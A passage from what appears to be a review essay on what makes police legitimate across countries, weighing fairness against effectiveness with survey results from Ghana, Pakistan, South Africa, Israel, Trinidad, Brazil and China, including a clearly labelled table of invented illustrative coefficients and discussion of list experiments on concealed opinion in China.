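| Quality of decisions | 0.13 | −0.23** | 0.01 |
| Quality of treatment | −0.14 | 0.01 | −0.08 |
| Neighbourhood security | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Police responsiveness | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
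| Obligation to obey | −0.02 | −0.15* | 0.05 |

Only lawfulness predicted support for vigilantism in all three towns. With the towns pooled, its coefficient was −0.20, and neither measure of effectiveness was significant. Effectiveness had not predicted support in Accra either, but there experience of corruption had not predicted it. Tankebe and Asif's separate models for each town explained between 10 and 14 per cent of the variation, so the models leave out most of what makes people approve of vigilantism.

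The results for Ravi count against the threshold explanation. People there felt least safe and rated the police as least responsive, so the explanation implies that they should have cared most about results and least about procedure. Yet Ravi was the only town where fair decisions predicted opposition to vigilantism, and effectiveness did not predict it in any of the three towns. This evidence is not decisive, because Ravi had the largest sample, which makes an effect easier to detect, and Tankebe and Asif tested the difference between towns only for lawfulness. All three towns may also lie below the threshold. Still, the threshold explanation does not seem to predict the result in Ravi.

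### What kind of failure corruption is

The Karachi residents cited corruption and ineffectiveness as if they were separate. Whether the two complaints are separate affects how much the Lahore results favour the normative account over the instrumental one.

Police corruption can be a failure of fairness, effectiveness or lawfulness. It is unfair when an officer takes money instead of deciding on the facts, so that a poor driver pays a fine that a richer one escapes. It weakens crime control when an officer takes a bribe to release a thief, and it is unlawful because the officer breaks the rules that give him his power. Tankebe and Asif classify corruption under lawfulness, and Huq, Jackson and Trinkner (2017), in *Legitimating practices*, likewise argue for looking beyond fair treatment to whether the police respect the limits of their legal authority. The effect of corruption on legitimacy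 supports the normative account if people object to it as unfair or unlawful, and the instrumental account if they object because it leaves thieves on the street.

In the first Lahore survey, perceived police effectiveness accounted for 70 per cent of corruption's effect on trust. Jackson and colleagues conclude that people who have encountered a lot of corruption distrust the police largely because they think the police are not dealing with crime. But the model included only two mediators, effectiveness and fairness, with no measure of whether people think officers obey the law. Any effect of perceived police lawlessness would therefore have been attributed to one of those two or counted as a direct effect of corruption.

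The wording of the survey question also affects the answer, because it covered only paying an officer to overlook one's own offence, a bargain that benefits the person who pays. Transparency International found in 2009 that Pakistanis also paid to have the police register a crime report and to avoid false arrest. A victim who has to pay before the police will record a burglary is dealing with a force that doesn't do its job, and someone who pays to escape a false arrest has suffered an injustice.

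The main result for trust holds however one classifies corruption. The coefficient of 0.63 for effectiveness comes from comparing people with the same experience of corruption, so moral disgust at bribery can't explain it, except to the extent that the two questions about that experience measure it badly. Experience of corruption accounted for only 20 per cent of the variation in ratings of effectiveness, so most of the variation in how people in Lahore rated police competence had some other source.

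The classification matters more for vigilantism, because corruption was the main predictor there. It kept its effect when Tankebe and Asif held fairness and effectiveness constant, which suggests that corruption is distinct from both. Lawfulness is the natural category for it, since people who have seen officers take bribes have little reason to leave punishment to them. But Tankebe and Asif also raise the possibility that people who break the law and buy their way out are readier to approve of violence, whatever they think of the police. Some of the corruption questions ask whether respondents have themselves paid a bribe or used a relative in the police to stop a case, so a high rate of "police corruption" partly reflects the respondents' own offences.

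Tankebe and Asif would also dispute that effectiveness is instrumental. They draw on Tankebe's work with the criminologist Anthony Bottoms, which argues that the public sees controlling crime as part of what the police are for, so people who demand it are holding the police to a shared standard and not just looking after themselves. On that view the 0.63 is as normative as the 0.34. The argument has some force, because a person can resent police failure in a neighbourhood where she doesn't live. But if every reason for supporting the police counts as normative, no survey could favour the instrumental account, and the comparison with New York would serve no purpose. *Blurring the distinction between empirical and normative legitimacy?* (Jackson and Bradford, 2019) raises the related problem of whether effectiveness and lawfulness are sources of legitimacy or parts of it.

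Researchers could settle some of this by asking separately about bribes that guilty people offer, bribes that officers extort from the innocent and bribes that victims pay to get help, and seeing which are associated with distrust. If only the victims' bribes were, corruption would look like a failure to deliver results. If extortion from the innocent were just as strongly associated with distrust, even among people who thought the police were good at catching criminals, corruption would look like a wrong in itself. But to learn whether low ratings cause the distrust, researchers have to change what the police do, as they have in trials of community policing in Pakistan.

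## South Africa, Israel and São Paulo: whether danger changes what people want from the police

People in Lahore had a low opinion of their police, but they also had crime to worry about, and either could explain why results mattered so much to them. The threshold explanation is that the police were the reason. Danger alone might have the same effect, since someone who expects to be mugged may not care how polite the police are. If so, even a good police force in a dangerous city would win support mainly through results, and training its officers in courtesy would achieve little.

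Danger could make police effectiveness matter more to people, or it could make fairness matter less. These are different effects, though people who write about the subject often treat them as one. Regression coefficients aren't shares of a fixed total, so the coefficient for effectiveness could rise from 0.1 to 0.4 while the one for fairness stayed at 0.5. The police would then have to be fair and also good at catching criminals. Several researchers write that insecurity may "crowd out" fairness, but that happens only if the coefficient for fairness falls, which would mean that rudeness by the police matters less in dangerous places.

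### South Africa

South Africa has a very high rate of violent crime, and its police spent decades enforcing apartheid. Bradford and colleagues asked whether people there still emphasise fair procedure or care more about what the police achieve. They measured legitimacy as normative alignment and obligation to obey. They considered perceived fairness, perceived effectiveness, concern about crime and people's opinion of the state in general as possible influences on it. Only about two-fifths of respondents thought the police would come quickly in an emergency.

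Fairness played a key role in legitimacy, but South Africans placed "greater emphasis" on effectiveness and on concerns about crime. This could mean greater than Britons or Americans do, or greater than South Africans place on fairness. Jackson, who worked on the survey, wrote in his 2018 review that effectiveness seems to be the stronger predictor of legitimacy in countries with a lot of crime and weak legal institutions, and gave South Africa as an example. Jackson, Pósch and colleagues (2022), in *Fear and legitimacy in São Paulo, Brazil*, claim only that effectiveness matters at least as much as fairness in such countries. Either way, fairness still mattered to South Africans, so these other concerns displaced it only partly, if at all.

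Bradford and colleagues suggested several things that might do the crowding out: people think the police are ineffective and corrupt, there is an enormous amount of crime, and the police belong to a state that used to oppress people and still performs badly. All are plausible, but in South Africa they occur together. Comparing the South African results with British ones doesn't separate them, because Britain differs in wealth and history as well as crime rate. The survey therefore can't show whether South Africans would care more about fairness if the streets were safer and everything else stayed the same.

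People also tended to see the police as more legitimate when they thought the wider state was successful and trustworthy. This fits neither the normative nor the instrumental account of policing very well. A woman who has waited ten years for a house from the government may think less of the police as a result, however fair or effective officers are. Alternatively, some people may be more contented with public institutions in general, which would explain part of the link between police effectiveness and legitimacy.

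A survey of 482 South African university students, *Procedural justice, police legitimacy, and performance*, is consistent with this, since students who thought the police were good at controlling crime tended to regard them as legitimate. The finding adds little on the question of danger, because the same association appears in many safe places.

### Sderot under rocket fire

To isolate the effect of danger, researchers need to compare places that have the same police and national history but different levels of danger. Israel came close to this. Militants in the Gaza Strip have fired rockets for years at Sderot, a small town nearby. Jonathan-Zamir and Weisburd (2013), in *The Effects of Security Threats on Antecedents of Police Legitimacy*, compared its residents with people in other Israeli communities that faced no specific threat at the time. They call this a quasi-experiment because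 they did not choose who lived under threat.

Researchers used regressions on survey answers to see how much police performance and procedural fairness each contributed to legitimacy in Sderot, where people were under threat, and in other communities. They expected people under threat to care more about performance and less about fairness. Performance did count for more in Sderot, but fairness did not count for less, and it was the most important source of legitimacy in both settings.

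The Israeli comparison is better evidence about the effect of danger than the South African survey because it holds much else constant. But Sderot differs from other Israeli towns in more than the rockets, and some of the people who minded the rockets most had probably moved away. A survey of ordinary size could also miss a small decline in the importance of fairness.

The bigger problem is that rockets aren't like crime. People don't expect local police to stop rockets, so residents of Sderot could feel in great danger without thinking any worse of the police, whereas a resident of Johannesburg who fears armed robbers can reasonably blame them. An attack from outside may also make people feel closer to their own authorities. Tyler has argued that people value fair treatment partly as a sign of their standing in a group, and that those who identify strongly with the group care most about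 being treated fairly. If he is right, rockets might make fairness matter more by strengthening that identification, while the need for protection made it matter less, and the two effects could cancel out. Sderot shows that people in danger can keep caring about fairness, but a threat from within the community might still affect them differently.

### Safe and unsafe neighbourhoods in Trinidad and Tobago

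Trinidad and Tobago has that kind of threat, and at first it looks like a clear case against crowding out, because fairness predicted crime reporting there and effectiveness alone did not. Kochel and her co-authors found this by interviewing recent victims of burglary, robbery and assault face to face. According to Jackson, obligation to obey had only a weak and non-significant link with reporting there, and fairness mattered more. He suggests that people come forward when they trust officers to treat them with respect and decide fairly. Researchers in Jamaica likewise found that obligation did not predict teenagers' willingness to cooperate. (The Crime and Justice Research Alliance claims that the Trinidad results also hold for Ghana, which can't be right, because Tankebe found that effectiveness did predict cooperation in Accra.)

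Two things weaken the case. First, effectiveness had no significant effect "alone", but it could still have an indirect one if people who think the police are effective see them as more legitimate and report crime for that reason. Second, the interviewers spoke to victims who had already decided whether to call the police, and those who had called had usually met an officer as a result. If a courteous officer led them to think the police are fair, that view would be associated with reporting crime even though the reporting came first.

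Kochel (2017), in *Legitimacy judgments in neighborhood context*, then tested the effect of danger directly, using nearly 3,000 surveys of residents of the same country. She used multilevel regression, which separates differences between neighbourhoods from differences between the people who live in them. In "good" neighbourhoods, people who thought the police were fair saw them as more legitimate, as did people who thought them effective. In neighbourhoods with a high security risk, only perceived effectiveness made a significant difference.

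This is the clearest evidence for crowding out in any of these countries. The people in both kinds of neighbourhood shared a national police force and a colonial past, so neither can explain the contrast. The contrast also supports the threshold explanation, which had seemed to fit Trinidad badly. Kochel concludes that fairness matters more as the police get better at preventing crime, which is what that explanation predicts. She therefore advises the police in dangerous neighbourhoods to focus on evidence-based methods without ignoring fairness. To confirm the pattern, researchers would have to follow a neighbourhood while its policing improved.

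The evidence still doesn't isolate the effect of danger, because residents of the risky neighbourhoods also held generally negative views of the police, which could produce the result without any change in what people value. If nearly everyone in a neighbourhood thinks the police are unfair, differences in perceived fairness can't do much to explain why some residents see the police as more legitimate than others do. A regression could then find no effect even if all the residents want respectful officers. Defenders of the threshold explanation make the same argument about effectiveness in rich countries, where most people take it for granted.

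### São Paulo

If danger makes people care more about results, the effect should be easy to see in Brazil. In a survey of 28 countries in the Americas in 2016 and 2017, Brazil ranked ninth for the share of people who had been victims of crime and third for fear of crime. People also have reason to fear the police. In São Paulo, officers pointed a gun at the citizen in almost half of the encounters that the police initiated between 2015 and 2018, and almost one in five 14-year-olds had seen officers beat someone. The military police, who do the everyday patrolling, have kept much the same organisation since the nineteenth century, when their main purpose was to suppress rebellion by enslaved people.

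Jackson and colleagues used one survey of the city to study where legitimacy comes from and another to study its effects. From the first survey, they analysed 2017 interviews with 928 people in eight contrasting neighbourhoods, the remaining members of a panel of 1,200 that began in 2015. They measured legitimacy as normative alignment and tried to predict it from people's opinions on whether the police are fair, are effective, respect the limits of their authority and treat rich white people better than poor black and brown people.

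In the model of normative alignment, fairness had a coefficient of 0.81 and effectiveness 0.12. Neither of the other opinions had a significant effect. The model explained 83 per cent of the variation.

They also tested whether people see the police as legitimate because they approve of police violence. Interviewers described three incidents based on real cases, in which officers attacked protesters, tortured a prisoner and murdered a suspect. Twenty-two per cent of respondents thought it good or excellent for the police to torture a drug dealer for information. Across the three incidents, 8 per cent supported the violence, 42 per cent strongly opposed it and the rest had mixed views. People who approved of the violence were no more likely than its opponents to think that the police shared their values, which is what normative alignment means.

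The results for fairness and effectiveness are almost the reverse of those from Lahore, where effectiveness predicted trust better than fairness did. Some of the contrast probably comes from overlapping questions, which favoured effectiveness in Lahore and fairness in São Paulo. In São Paulo, normative alignment meant a belief that the police generally act in the right way, and it would be odd to think that officers decide fairly and treat people with respect but don't act in the right way. Jackson and colleagues left trustworthy motives out of their fairness questions to keep fairness and normative alignment separate, but the 83 per cent figure suggests they didn't entirely succeed.

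Differences in survey questions less easily explain the contrast between São Paulo and South Africa. Bradford and colleagues measured normative alignment in South Africa too, and Jackson's review lists their survey among the few that measure legitimacy and its possible sources in the same way. People in the two places seem to have had similar opinions of police service. In São Paulo, 42 per cent thought the local police responded well to emergency calls, and two-fifths of South Africans expected the police to come quickly. Both places had high crime and a police force with a brutal past. Yet fairness mattered far more than effectiveness in São Paulo, while in South Africa effectiveness mattered at least nearly as much as fairness.

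### How fear can pass for duty

In the other São Paulo survey, from 2015, interviewers asked 1,804 people across the city whether they had a duty to obey police officers even if they thought the officers were wrong. Seventy-four per cent said yes. Researchers usually take a yes to mean that the respondent accepts the authority of the police, so this result would normally suggest a very legitimate police force.

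The interviewers then asked why. Of those who had said yes, 46 per cent gave the kind of reason researchers have in mind, for example that a police officer represents the law and deserves respect. The other 54 per cent said they would obey to avoid the consequences. One respondent explained that "If you do not obey, you can get beaten." So 40 per cent of the whole sample had said they had a duty to obey when they meant that they had no sensible alternative, which is the confusion Tankebe worried about in Accra.

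In Nigeria, dull compulsion had almost no correlation with legitimacy, which seemed to count against him. The São Paulo interviews show how both can be true. The table regroups Jackson and colleagues' counts to compare people who said they were afraid of the police with those who said they weren't.

| Answer and reason | Afraid of the police (414 people) | Not afraid (952 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, because the police have rightful authority | 24% | 40% |
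| Yes, to avoid the consequences | 50% | 34% |
| No, because the police have no right to expect obedience | 20% | 19% |
| No, because obeying a wrong order would be wrong | 6% | 7% |
| All who answered yes | 74% | 74% |

Frightened people were exactly as likely as everyone else to say that they had a duty to obey. But about two-thirds of the frightened people who said yes were thinking of the consequences, compared with fewer than half of the others. Many people who report a duty are therefore really reporting prudence, and a survey that records only yes or no can find no correlation between fear and felt duty even though fear changes what people mean by yes.

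The 40 per cent may be too high, because it is easier to say "I don't want a beating" than to explain why one defers to the law. Jackson and colleagues point out that more articulate people may give fuller answers to open questions. Of those who would obey to avoid the consequences, 61 per cent said they were not afraid of the police. Some may calmly see no point in arguing with an armed officer.

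Some people also both feared and respected the police. One in five people who accepted the police's authority were afraid of them, as were 15 per cent of those who said that officers always act as they should. Jackson and colleagues therefore tested whether fear and consent are two separate attitudes, as researchers normally assume, or opposite ends of one. A single scale fitted the answers better. It runs from people who fear the police, think they behave badly and reject their authority to people who feel a moral duty to obey officers and believe that they act properly. People with mixed feelings fall in between.

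If people think this way, it makes less sense to ask whether fear or consent matters more, because a person who moves towards one moves away from the other. But this applies only to fear of the police. Someone can reject the authority of the police and still want them to catch burglars, and the single scale didn't include opinions of how well the police fight crime, the instrumental motive that mattered in Accra and Lahore.

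Respondents also said which of several kinds of crime they had committed. Whether they said they had a duty to obey did not predict their answers. Once Jackson and colleagues took the reasons for obeying into account, people who accepted the authority of the police had 30 per cent lower odds of reporting more kinds of offence than people who would obey to avoid the consequences. The scale from fear to consent also predicted offending. For an otherwise typical respondent, the estimated chance of reporting no offences was 25 per cent near the fearful end, 37 per cent in the middle and 50 per cent near the consenting end.

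As in Chicago, personal morality strongly influenced compliance, even with legitimacy in the model. As usual, causation could also run the other way, because people who break the law have more reason to fear the police. Still, a researcher using only the standard question would have concluded that duty to obey is unrelated to lawbreaking in São Paulo. Some of the weak results for obligation in other countries with violent police may have the same cause.

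### What danger explains

Only the Israeli comparison comes close to isolating the effect of danger, and there people under threat gave more weight to police performance and no less to fairness. Danger alone may therefore explain part of the emphasis that South Africans put on effectiveness, but it probably can't explain why fairness would lose importance, as it seems to have done in the risky neighbourhoods of Trinidad.

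People in those neighbourhoods distrusted the police and had reason to be afraid, so perhaps fairness loses ground only when danger and distrust come together. But São Paulo had plenty of both, and the coefficient for fairness was still nearly seven times that for effectiveness. Even if overlapping questions inflated that figure, they are unlikely to have hidden a strong preference for results. A direct test would use the São Paulo questions to see whether the coefficients differ between safer and more dangerous neighbourhoods. Jackson and colleagues adjusted for the neighbourhood, which removes differences in average legitimacy, but they assumed that fairness and effectiveness had the same effects everywhere in the city. With fewer than 120 people in each neighbourhood, they would have struggled to detect a difference anyway.

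Danger may matter more later, when someone who already trusts the police decides whether to help them. *Trust, Risk and Public Willingness to Cooperate with the Police* (2026) combined a survey of 319 residents with focus groups and found that trust predicted cooperation only over minor, low-risk incidents. Trust did not predict willingness to report assaults, drug sales or corruption in the same way, and focus group participants mentioned fear of reprisals. The sample was small, but fear is a plausible explanation. A witness to a drug deal may think the police are fair and effective and still keep quiet because the dealer knows where she lives. To get her evidence, the police would have to protect her after she gave it.

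## China: fair treatment, results and an authoritarian police

Tyler developed his account in the United States, where residents can sue the police, complain about them in the press and vote out the officials who run them. In China the police serve a Communist Party that permits no organised opposition, and residents have few ways to hold officers to account. The criminologist Ivan Sun and his colleagues reasoned that police with so much power and so little scrutiny are prone to abuse people and to manipulate evidence of their performance. Residents might therefore judge the legitimacy of the police more by whether they control crime, spread their services evenly and obey the law, all of which Tyler ranked below fairness.

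The opposite guess is also reasonable, because people who are used to officials ignoring them may think highly of one who listens. The Chinese surveys give some support to both guesses, but recent experiments raise doubts about how honestly people answer such surveys.

### Two surveys of cooperation

*Procedural Justice, Legitimacy, and Public Cooperation with Police* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2017) uses a survey of about 1,000 residents of one Chinese city to test whether Tyler's model applies there. Its regressions estimate how much fair treatment, fair outcomes and police effectiveness influence willingness to cooperate, both directly and through legitimacy.

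As in the United States, residents who thought the police were fair saw them as more legitimate and were more willing to help them. But effectiveness was the strongest predictor of legitimacy. Effectiveness and fair outcomes affected cooperation mainly by raising legitimacy.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the data largely support Tyler's key arguments. That is true of the chain that runs from people's judgements of the police to legitimacy and on to cooperation. It isn't true of the ranking, because in New York fairness was a much stronger source of legitimacy than police performance was. (Jackson and Bradford later listed China among the countries where fairness is the strongest source, citing a 2017 article by Sun's team. If they meant this one, it found otherwise.)

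The finding doesn't fit a simple instrumental account either, because someone who calls the police only because they are useful doesn't need to believe in their right to power first. In this city, good results seem to have made residents see the police as more legitimate, and that belief made residents more willing to help.

The team also tested Tyler's scales and found that their internal consistency and discriminant validity "appear questionable" in the Chinese data. Internal consistency means that people who agree with one question in a scale tend to agree with the others. Discriminant validity means that scales with different names measure different things. Scales had also failed in Accra and Lahore, where trust and obligation didn't belong in one score. Sun and colleagues recommend writing new questions for China.

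In the second survey, from Shanghai, Li, Sun and colleagues (2021) asked about the legitimacy of both the law and the police (*The mediating roles of law legitimacy and police legitimacy in predicting cooperation*). People who thought the police were fair trusted them more and were more willing to obey them. Fairness had no significant total effect on willingness to cooperate, while effectiveness increased it directly. Fairness was still linked to cooperation indirectly, through legitimacy, and police legitimacy was a more important link than the law's.

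Fairness raises legitimacy and legitimacy raises cooperation, but fairness has no significant effect on cooperation. This is because an effect that passes through several steps is weaker than the effect at any one step. The coefficients in the table are invented to match the pattern of findings in each city.

| Invented data | Effect on legitimacy | Effect of legitimacy on cooperation | Indirect effect | Direct effect | Total effect |
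|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First city: fairness | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| First city: effectiveness | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Shanghai: fairness | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.06 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Shanghai: effectiveness | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

In the invented Shanghai, fairness has a bigger effect on legitimacy than in the other city (0.40 against 0.30), but legitimacy has little effect on cooperation, so the indirect effect of fairness on cooperation is only 0.06. A small negative direct effect reduces the total to 0.03. With 1,000 respondents, each coefficient has a margin of error of roughly 0.07, so a researcher couldn't tell 0.03 from zero but could easily detect 0.23. The indirect effect can still be statistically significant, because the effects of fairness on legitimacy and of legitimacy on cooperation are both significant.

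In the real surveys, fairness predicted cooperation in the first city but not in Shanghai. Adding the legitimacy of the law to the Shanghai model can't explain this difference, because in a linear model an extra link between fairness and cooperation changes how the total effect divides into direct and indirect parts, but not the total. The difference must come from the cities, the samples, the wording of the questions or the other variables held constant.

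The Shanghai pattern resembles the one Pryce, Johnson and Maguire found among Ghanaian immigrants in the United States. Since one group lives under an authoritarian government and the other under a democratic one, the form of government doesn't seem necessary to explain the pattern.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Neighborhood context, police legitimacy and willingness to help the police in Shanghai*, also found that residents were more willing to work with the police in neighbourhoods with more collective efficacy, which is roughly how far neighbours trust one another and will act together for the common good. Neither the normative nor the instrumental account does much to explain this result, because both are about what people think of the police. The same four researchers wrote both Shanghai articles, probably from the same interviews.

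### Why people in China say they obey the law

In China, as elsewhere, compliance and cooperation have different predictors. *Legitimacy versus morality* tested several motives for obeying four groups of laws. People's moral view of the behaviour was the strongest predictor for all four, while legitimacy predicted compliance more strongly for some groups than for others. Morality was also the strongest predictor in Chicago.

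The study found that the perceived severity of punishment predicted compliance with all four groups of laws, while the perceived risk of getting caught predicted it with none. Deterrence researchers usually find that the chance of getting caught matters more than the size of the penalty. The study also found that legitimacy was more closely related to fair procedure than to effectiveness or the even distribution of police services. That contradicts what Sun's team found in their city, so the Chinese evidence on the main source of legitimacy is divided.

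*Legitimacy versus morality* concludes that China is a law-abiding society governed by morality, but survey answers can't establish that much. People who have broken a law may deny it. They may also understate how wrong they think breaking it is, or overstate it to give the proper answer. Misreporting of either kind would affect the correlation between morality and compliance.

Fairness plays a larger part in young people's answers. *Police Legitimacy and Compliance With the Law Among Chinese Youth* (2018) reports on 711 high-school students. Students who thought the police were fair and shared their values supported the police more, and those who supported the police more reported more compliance. Students who thought the police treated different groups evenly reported more compliance regardless of how much they supported the police. Students whom the police had questioned reported less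 compliance, though this may be because the police question students who break rules.

### Whether effectiveness is part of legitimacy

These studies treat effectiveness as a possible cause of legitimacy, whereas Anthony Bottoms and Justice Tankebe treat it as part of legitimacy. They describe legitimacy as a continuing dialogue in which those with power claim the right to hold it and the public responds. In Tankebe's version, legitimacy consists of the public's judgements of the police on fair process, fair outcomes, effectiveness and lawfulness. He treats obligation to obey, which Tyler and Jackson count as part of legitimacy, as one of its results.

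The argument for including effectiveness is that anyone who claims a right to govern must try to meet people's basic needs, such as safety.

In 2013 Tankebe tested the definition on a survey of Londoners using confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher assumes that a few underlying attitudes produce the answers to many questions, then checks whether those attitudes can reproduce the correlations among the answers. A model with four attitudes, including effectiveness, fitted well, and so did a model without effectiveness. Tankebe took this to mean that effectiveness belongs in legitimacy.

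Sun and a partly different team repeated the test in 2018 in a coastal city in southern China. They added a fifth attitude underlying the other four, which they called legitimacy, and the model fitted well, scoring 0.98 on an index where 1 is a perfect fit. People who scored higher on this legitimacy factor felt more obliged to obey the police, which partly explained why they were also more willing to cooperate. The team concluded that Tankebe was right that the four judgements make up legitimacy itself.

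(They may have used the same interviews as in 2017. The published fit statistics imply about 930 respondents, which is what one would expect from a survey of about 1,000 after dropping incomplete answers.)

Jackson and Bradford replied in the same journal in 2019. They had asked for the data and not received it, but decided they didn't need it. They argued that factor analysis can't determine what a factor should be called. If the label "legitimacy" in Sun's model is changed to "possible sources of legitimacy", every number stays the same, including the fit, so the model doesn't support one side over the other.

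They also argued that if adding effectiveness had made Tankebe's model fit worse, the most likely reason would have been a badly worded question or two, not that the public thinks results are irrelevant to legitimacy. The test of the fifth factor was especially easy to pass, because a single factor behind four attitudes uses four numbers to reproduce the six correlations between them, which left little chance of a poor fit.

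Jackson and Bradford then fitted a version of Tankebe's model separately in thirty countries, most of them European, plus the United States and South Africa, and it fitted adequately in every one. By Tankebe's reasoning, this would mean that people in all thirty have exactly the same idea of what makes the police legitimate. Jackson and Bradford think the fit shows only that criminologists have written good questions about four related opinions.

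Their reply is convincing about the method, but the question of definition remains. The four judgements seem to be separable from the belief that an authority has a right to its power. A resident could think that a private security firm is polite, even-handed, law-abiding and good at stopping burglaries, and still not think that its guards may order her about. Another could regard the police as the rightful authority but have no hope that they will catch anyone. If people can hold these combinations of views, it makes sense to measure legitimacy separately from the four judgements.

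Measuring opinions of police effectiveness separately from legitimacy also makes it possible to compare fairness with results, as the work of Sun's team illustrates. In 2017 they reported that effectiveness was the strongest predictor of legitimacy, which seems to support the instrumental account. In 2018 they counted the same kind of opinion as part of legitimacy, and legitimacy predicted cooperation, which seems to support the normative account. The findings could differ in this way even if Chinese residents' opinions had not changed.

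Tankebe's definition is somewhat less vague than Jackson's normative alignment because it covers four concrete things. Jackson's questions about alignment are so close to the questions about fairness that the two are hard to separate, as in São Paulo. Tankebe's measure also leaves out obligation, which helps in a country where people may have other reasons to say that they must obey.

### Performance legitimacy

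Political scientists have a similar argument about the Chinese state as a whole. The usual view is that the Communist Party has performance legitimacy, meaning that people accept its rule because it has delivered economic growth and, since the early 2000s, free schooling, health insurance and pensions. Others argue that people also judge the government by how it makes decisions. This debate is about leaders, but it also applies to the police if people judge them partly by what they think of the state, as South Africans seem to.

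Birney (2017), in *Beyond Performance Legitimacy*, tested the usual view with a 2012 survey of 2,300 people in 80 localities. She measured legitimacy as trust in leaders, on a scale from 0 to 3. To explain it, she relied mainly on what people said had happened to them rather than on their opinions. Someone who is cheerful about everything will say both that the government is open and that they trust it, so the two answers will correlate even if openness doesn't cause trust.

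The table gives standardised coefficients from her basic regression. An asterisk marks a statistically significant one.

| | Neighbourhood leaders | Provincial leaders | Central leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 3) | 1.64 | 2.13 | 2.46 |
| Open neighbourhood elections | 0.14* | 0.10* | 0.03 |
| Had seen how to contact officials or make suggestions | 0.11* | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Exposure to corruption | −0.22* | −0.10* | −0.02 |
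| Economic growth in the county | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Family income | 0.08 | 0.08* | 0.04 |
| Had seen information about health insurance | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.09* |
| Traditional values | 0.13* | 0.16* | 0.14* |

Measures of procedure, but not of performance, predicted trust in neighbourhood leaders. Corruption also reduced trust in provincial leaders, whom most respondents had never dealt with. No measure of procedure predicted trust in central leaders. The only measure of performance that did was having seen information about health insurance, which isn't the same as benefiting from the policy. Growth in the respondent's own county didn't predict trust at any level.

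Local leaders might allow open elections only where people already trust them, so trust could explain the elections. To address this, Birney used the date when each province reached its fifth round of village elections. Provinces that started early developed better systems for running elections, and she argues that the date has no other connection with how people feel about their leaders today. She still found that open elections affected trust in neighbourhood leaders. This makes her explanation more likely but doesn't prove it, because provinces that started late may differ in other ways too.

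Her results contradict the strong version of performance legitimacy, that Chinese people don't care about procedure, but they don't show that performance is unimportant. Hardship, such as going without food or medical care, increased people's stated willingness to protest about as much as corruption did (0.15 and 0.17). She also counts corruption as a failure of procedure, though, as in Lahore, it may be partly a failure to deliver results. Only 8 per cent of respondents expressed distrust of central leaders, which left little variation in trust for any predictor to explain.

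### Whether people say what they think

That 8 per cent may be too low. In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, more than 90 per cent of people said they supported the Party when asked directly, but only 50 to 70 per cent did in a list experiment, a more anonymous method. The researchers consider even this an upper limit, because the method may not remove every reason to pretend. They recommend that scholars stop using direct questions to measure political opinion in China.

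A list experiment lets people answer a sensitive question without revealing their own opinion. *The shadow of social desirability bias* (Li, Lü and colleagues, 2026) describes one from a 2015 national survey. Interviewers asked a random half of the respondents how many of four groups they trusted (doctors, scientists, teachers and lawyers), but not which ones. They asked the other half the same question with county officials added to the list. If the first half trusted 3.0 groups on average and the second half 3.2, about 20 per cent must trust county officials.

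The actual estimate was 23.4 per cent. When another national survey asked people directly a year earlier to rate their trust in the same officials, the figure was 37.8 per cent. The comparison is imperfect because the surveys used different questions and the researchers had to decide which ratings out of ten counted as trust. But they compared only places that both surveys covered, with more than 12,000 respondents in each survey, and a repeat of the direct question in 2016 gave much the same result as in 2014.

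They then looked at what predicts trust. When asked directly, people who had health insurance or a pension reported more trust in local officials, as the theory of performance legitimacy predicts. This relation disappeared in the list experiment, where the estimate for health insurance was negative but not significant and those for pensions were close to zero. List experiments are imprecise, but estimates of zero or below would not clearly support the theory even if they were more precise. Some of the evidence for performance legitimacy may therefore come from people's reluctance to criticise officials.

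The discrepancy matters for the police surveys because they too depend on predictors of attitudes. If everyone exaggerated their trust in the police by the same amount, the average would be wrong but the coefficients would not. Coefficients go wrong when exaggeration goes together with the predictor, and in the police surveys it probably does, because the predictors are also opinions of the police. A cautious respondent may say that officers are fair, effective and legitimate, while a less cautious neighbour with the same private opinions criticises them on all three. A regression would then find that fairness and effectiveness both predict legitimacy, even if part of what it detected was caution. In Sun's 2018 model, the single factor behind the four judgements could be partly caution as well. (Caution can't be the whole explanation, because the four judgements also go together in democracies.)

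It's much harder to say whether this favours fairness or effectiveness. If people find it more dangerous to call the police abusive than slow, they will answer less honestly about fairness, and fairness may look less important than it is. The opposite is also possible. Li, Lü and colleagues found that nobody can reliably predict the direction of this bias, since studies disagree about which groups falsify their answers. Anyone who compares these surveys with a language model's answers in Mandarin faces the same uncertainty.

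The police surveys still have some value. Other experiments suggest that fear doesn't explain all of the high trust in the Chinese government, and people criticise local authorities fairly freely. Even when asked directly, most respondents didn't say they trusted county officials, and ordinary police officers are closer to these officials than to the central leadership. But the order of the predictors within one survey is weak evidence, particularly when the differences are small.

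Li, Lü and colleagues also tested ways to get more reliable results from direct questions. Following the same people over time gave results closer to those of the list experiment, perhaps because someone who is always cautious is cautious in both interviews, so their caution doesn't affect the change between them. Matching people on characteristics such as age and education did not help. The police surveys interviewed people once and used regressions to adjust for differences between them, so they probably have the same weakness as matching.

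### An experiment with an imaginary country

Fu, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Does Legality Produce Political Legitimacy?*, found another way round the problem, which was to ask about a country that doesn't exist. In spring 2021 they recruited 1,040 urban Chinese internet users and had them read four short stories about "Country W". In each, the authorities restricted something: street vendors, fireworks, television series or posts on an online forum. The researchers varied four details at random:

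- whether the government issued formal rules
- whether it published them
- whether it trained the people who enforced them
- whether someone affected by a decision got an explanation when he asked for one

In one story, a streaming platform removes a South Korean series that a Mr Zhang has been looking forward to, and he asks why. In some versions the platform replies that the series broke a rule on violent and vulgar content, and in others it ignores him. In every version the platform removes the same number of series and satisfies the same share of users, so its results are identical.

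Readers rated the authorities' action 0.3 standard deviations more legitimate when the person got an explanation. Training the enforcers raised legitimacy by half as much. Issuing rules and publishing them made no difference. The effects were similar for richer and poorer readers and for stronger and weaker supporters of the Chinese government. In a second experiment with 420 people, the explanation had the same effect whether or not any formal law existed.

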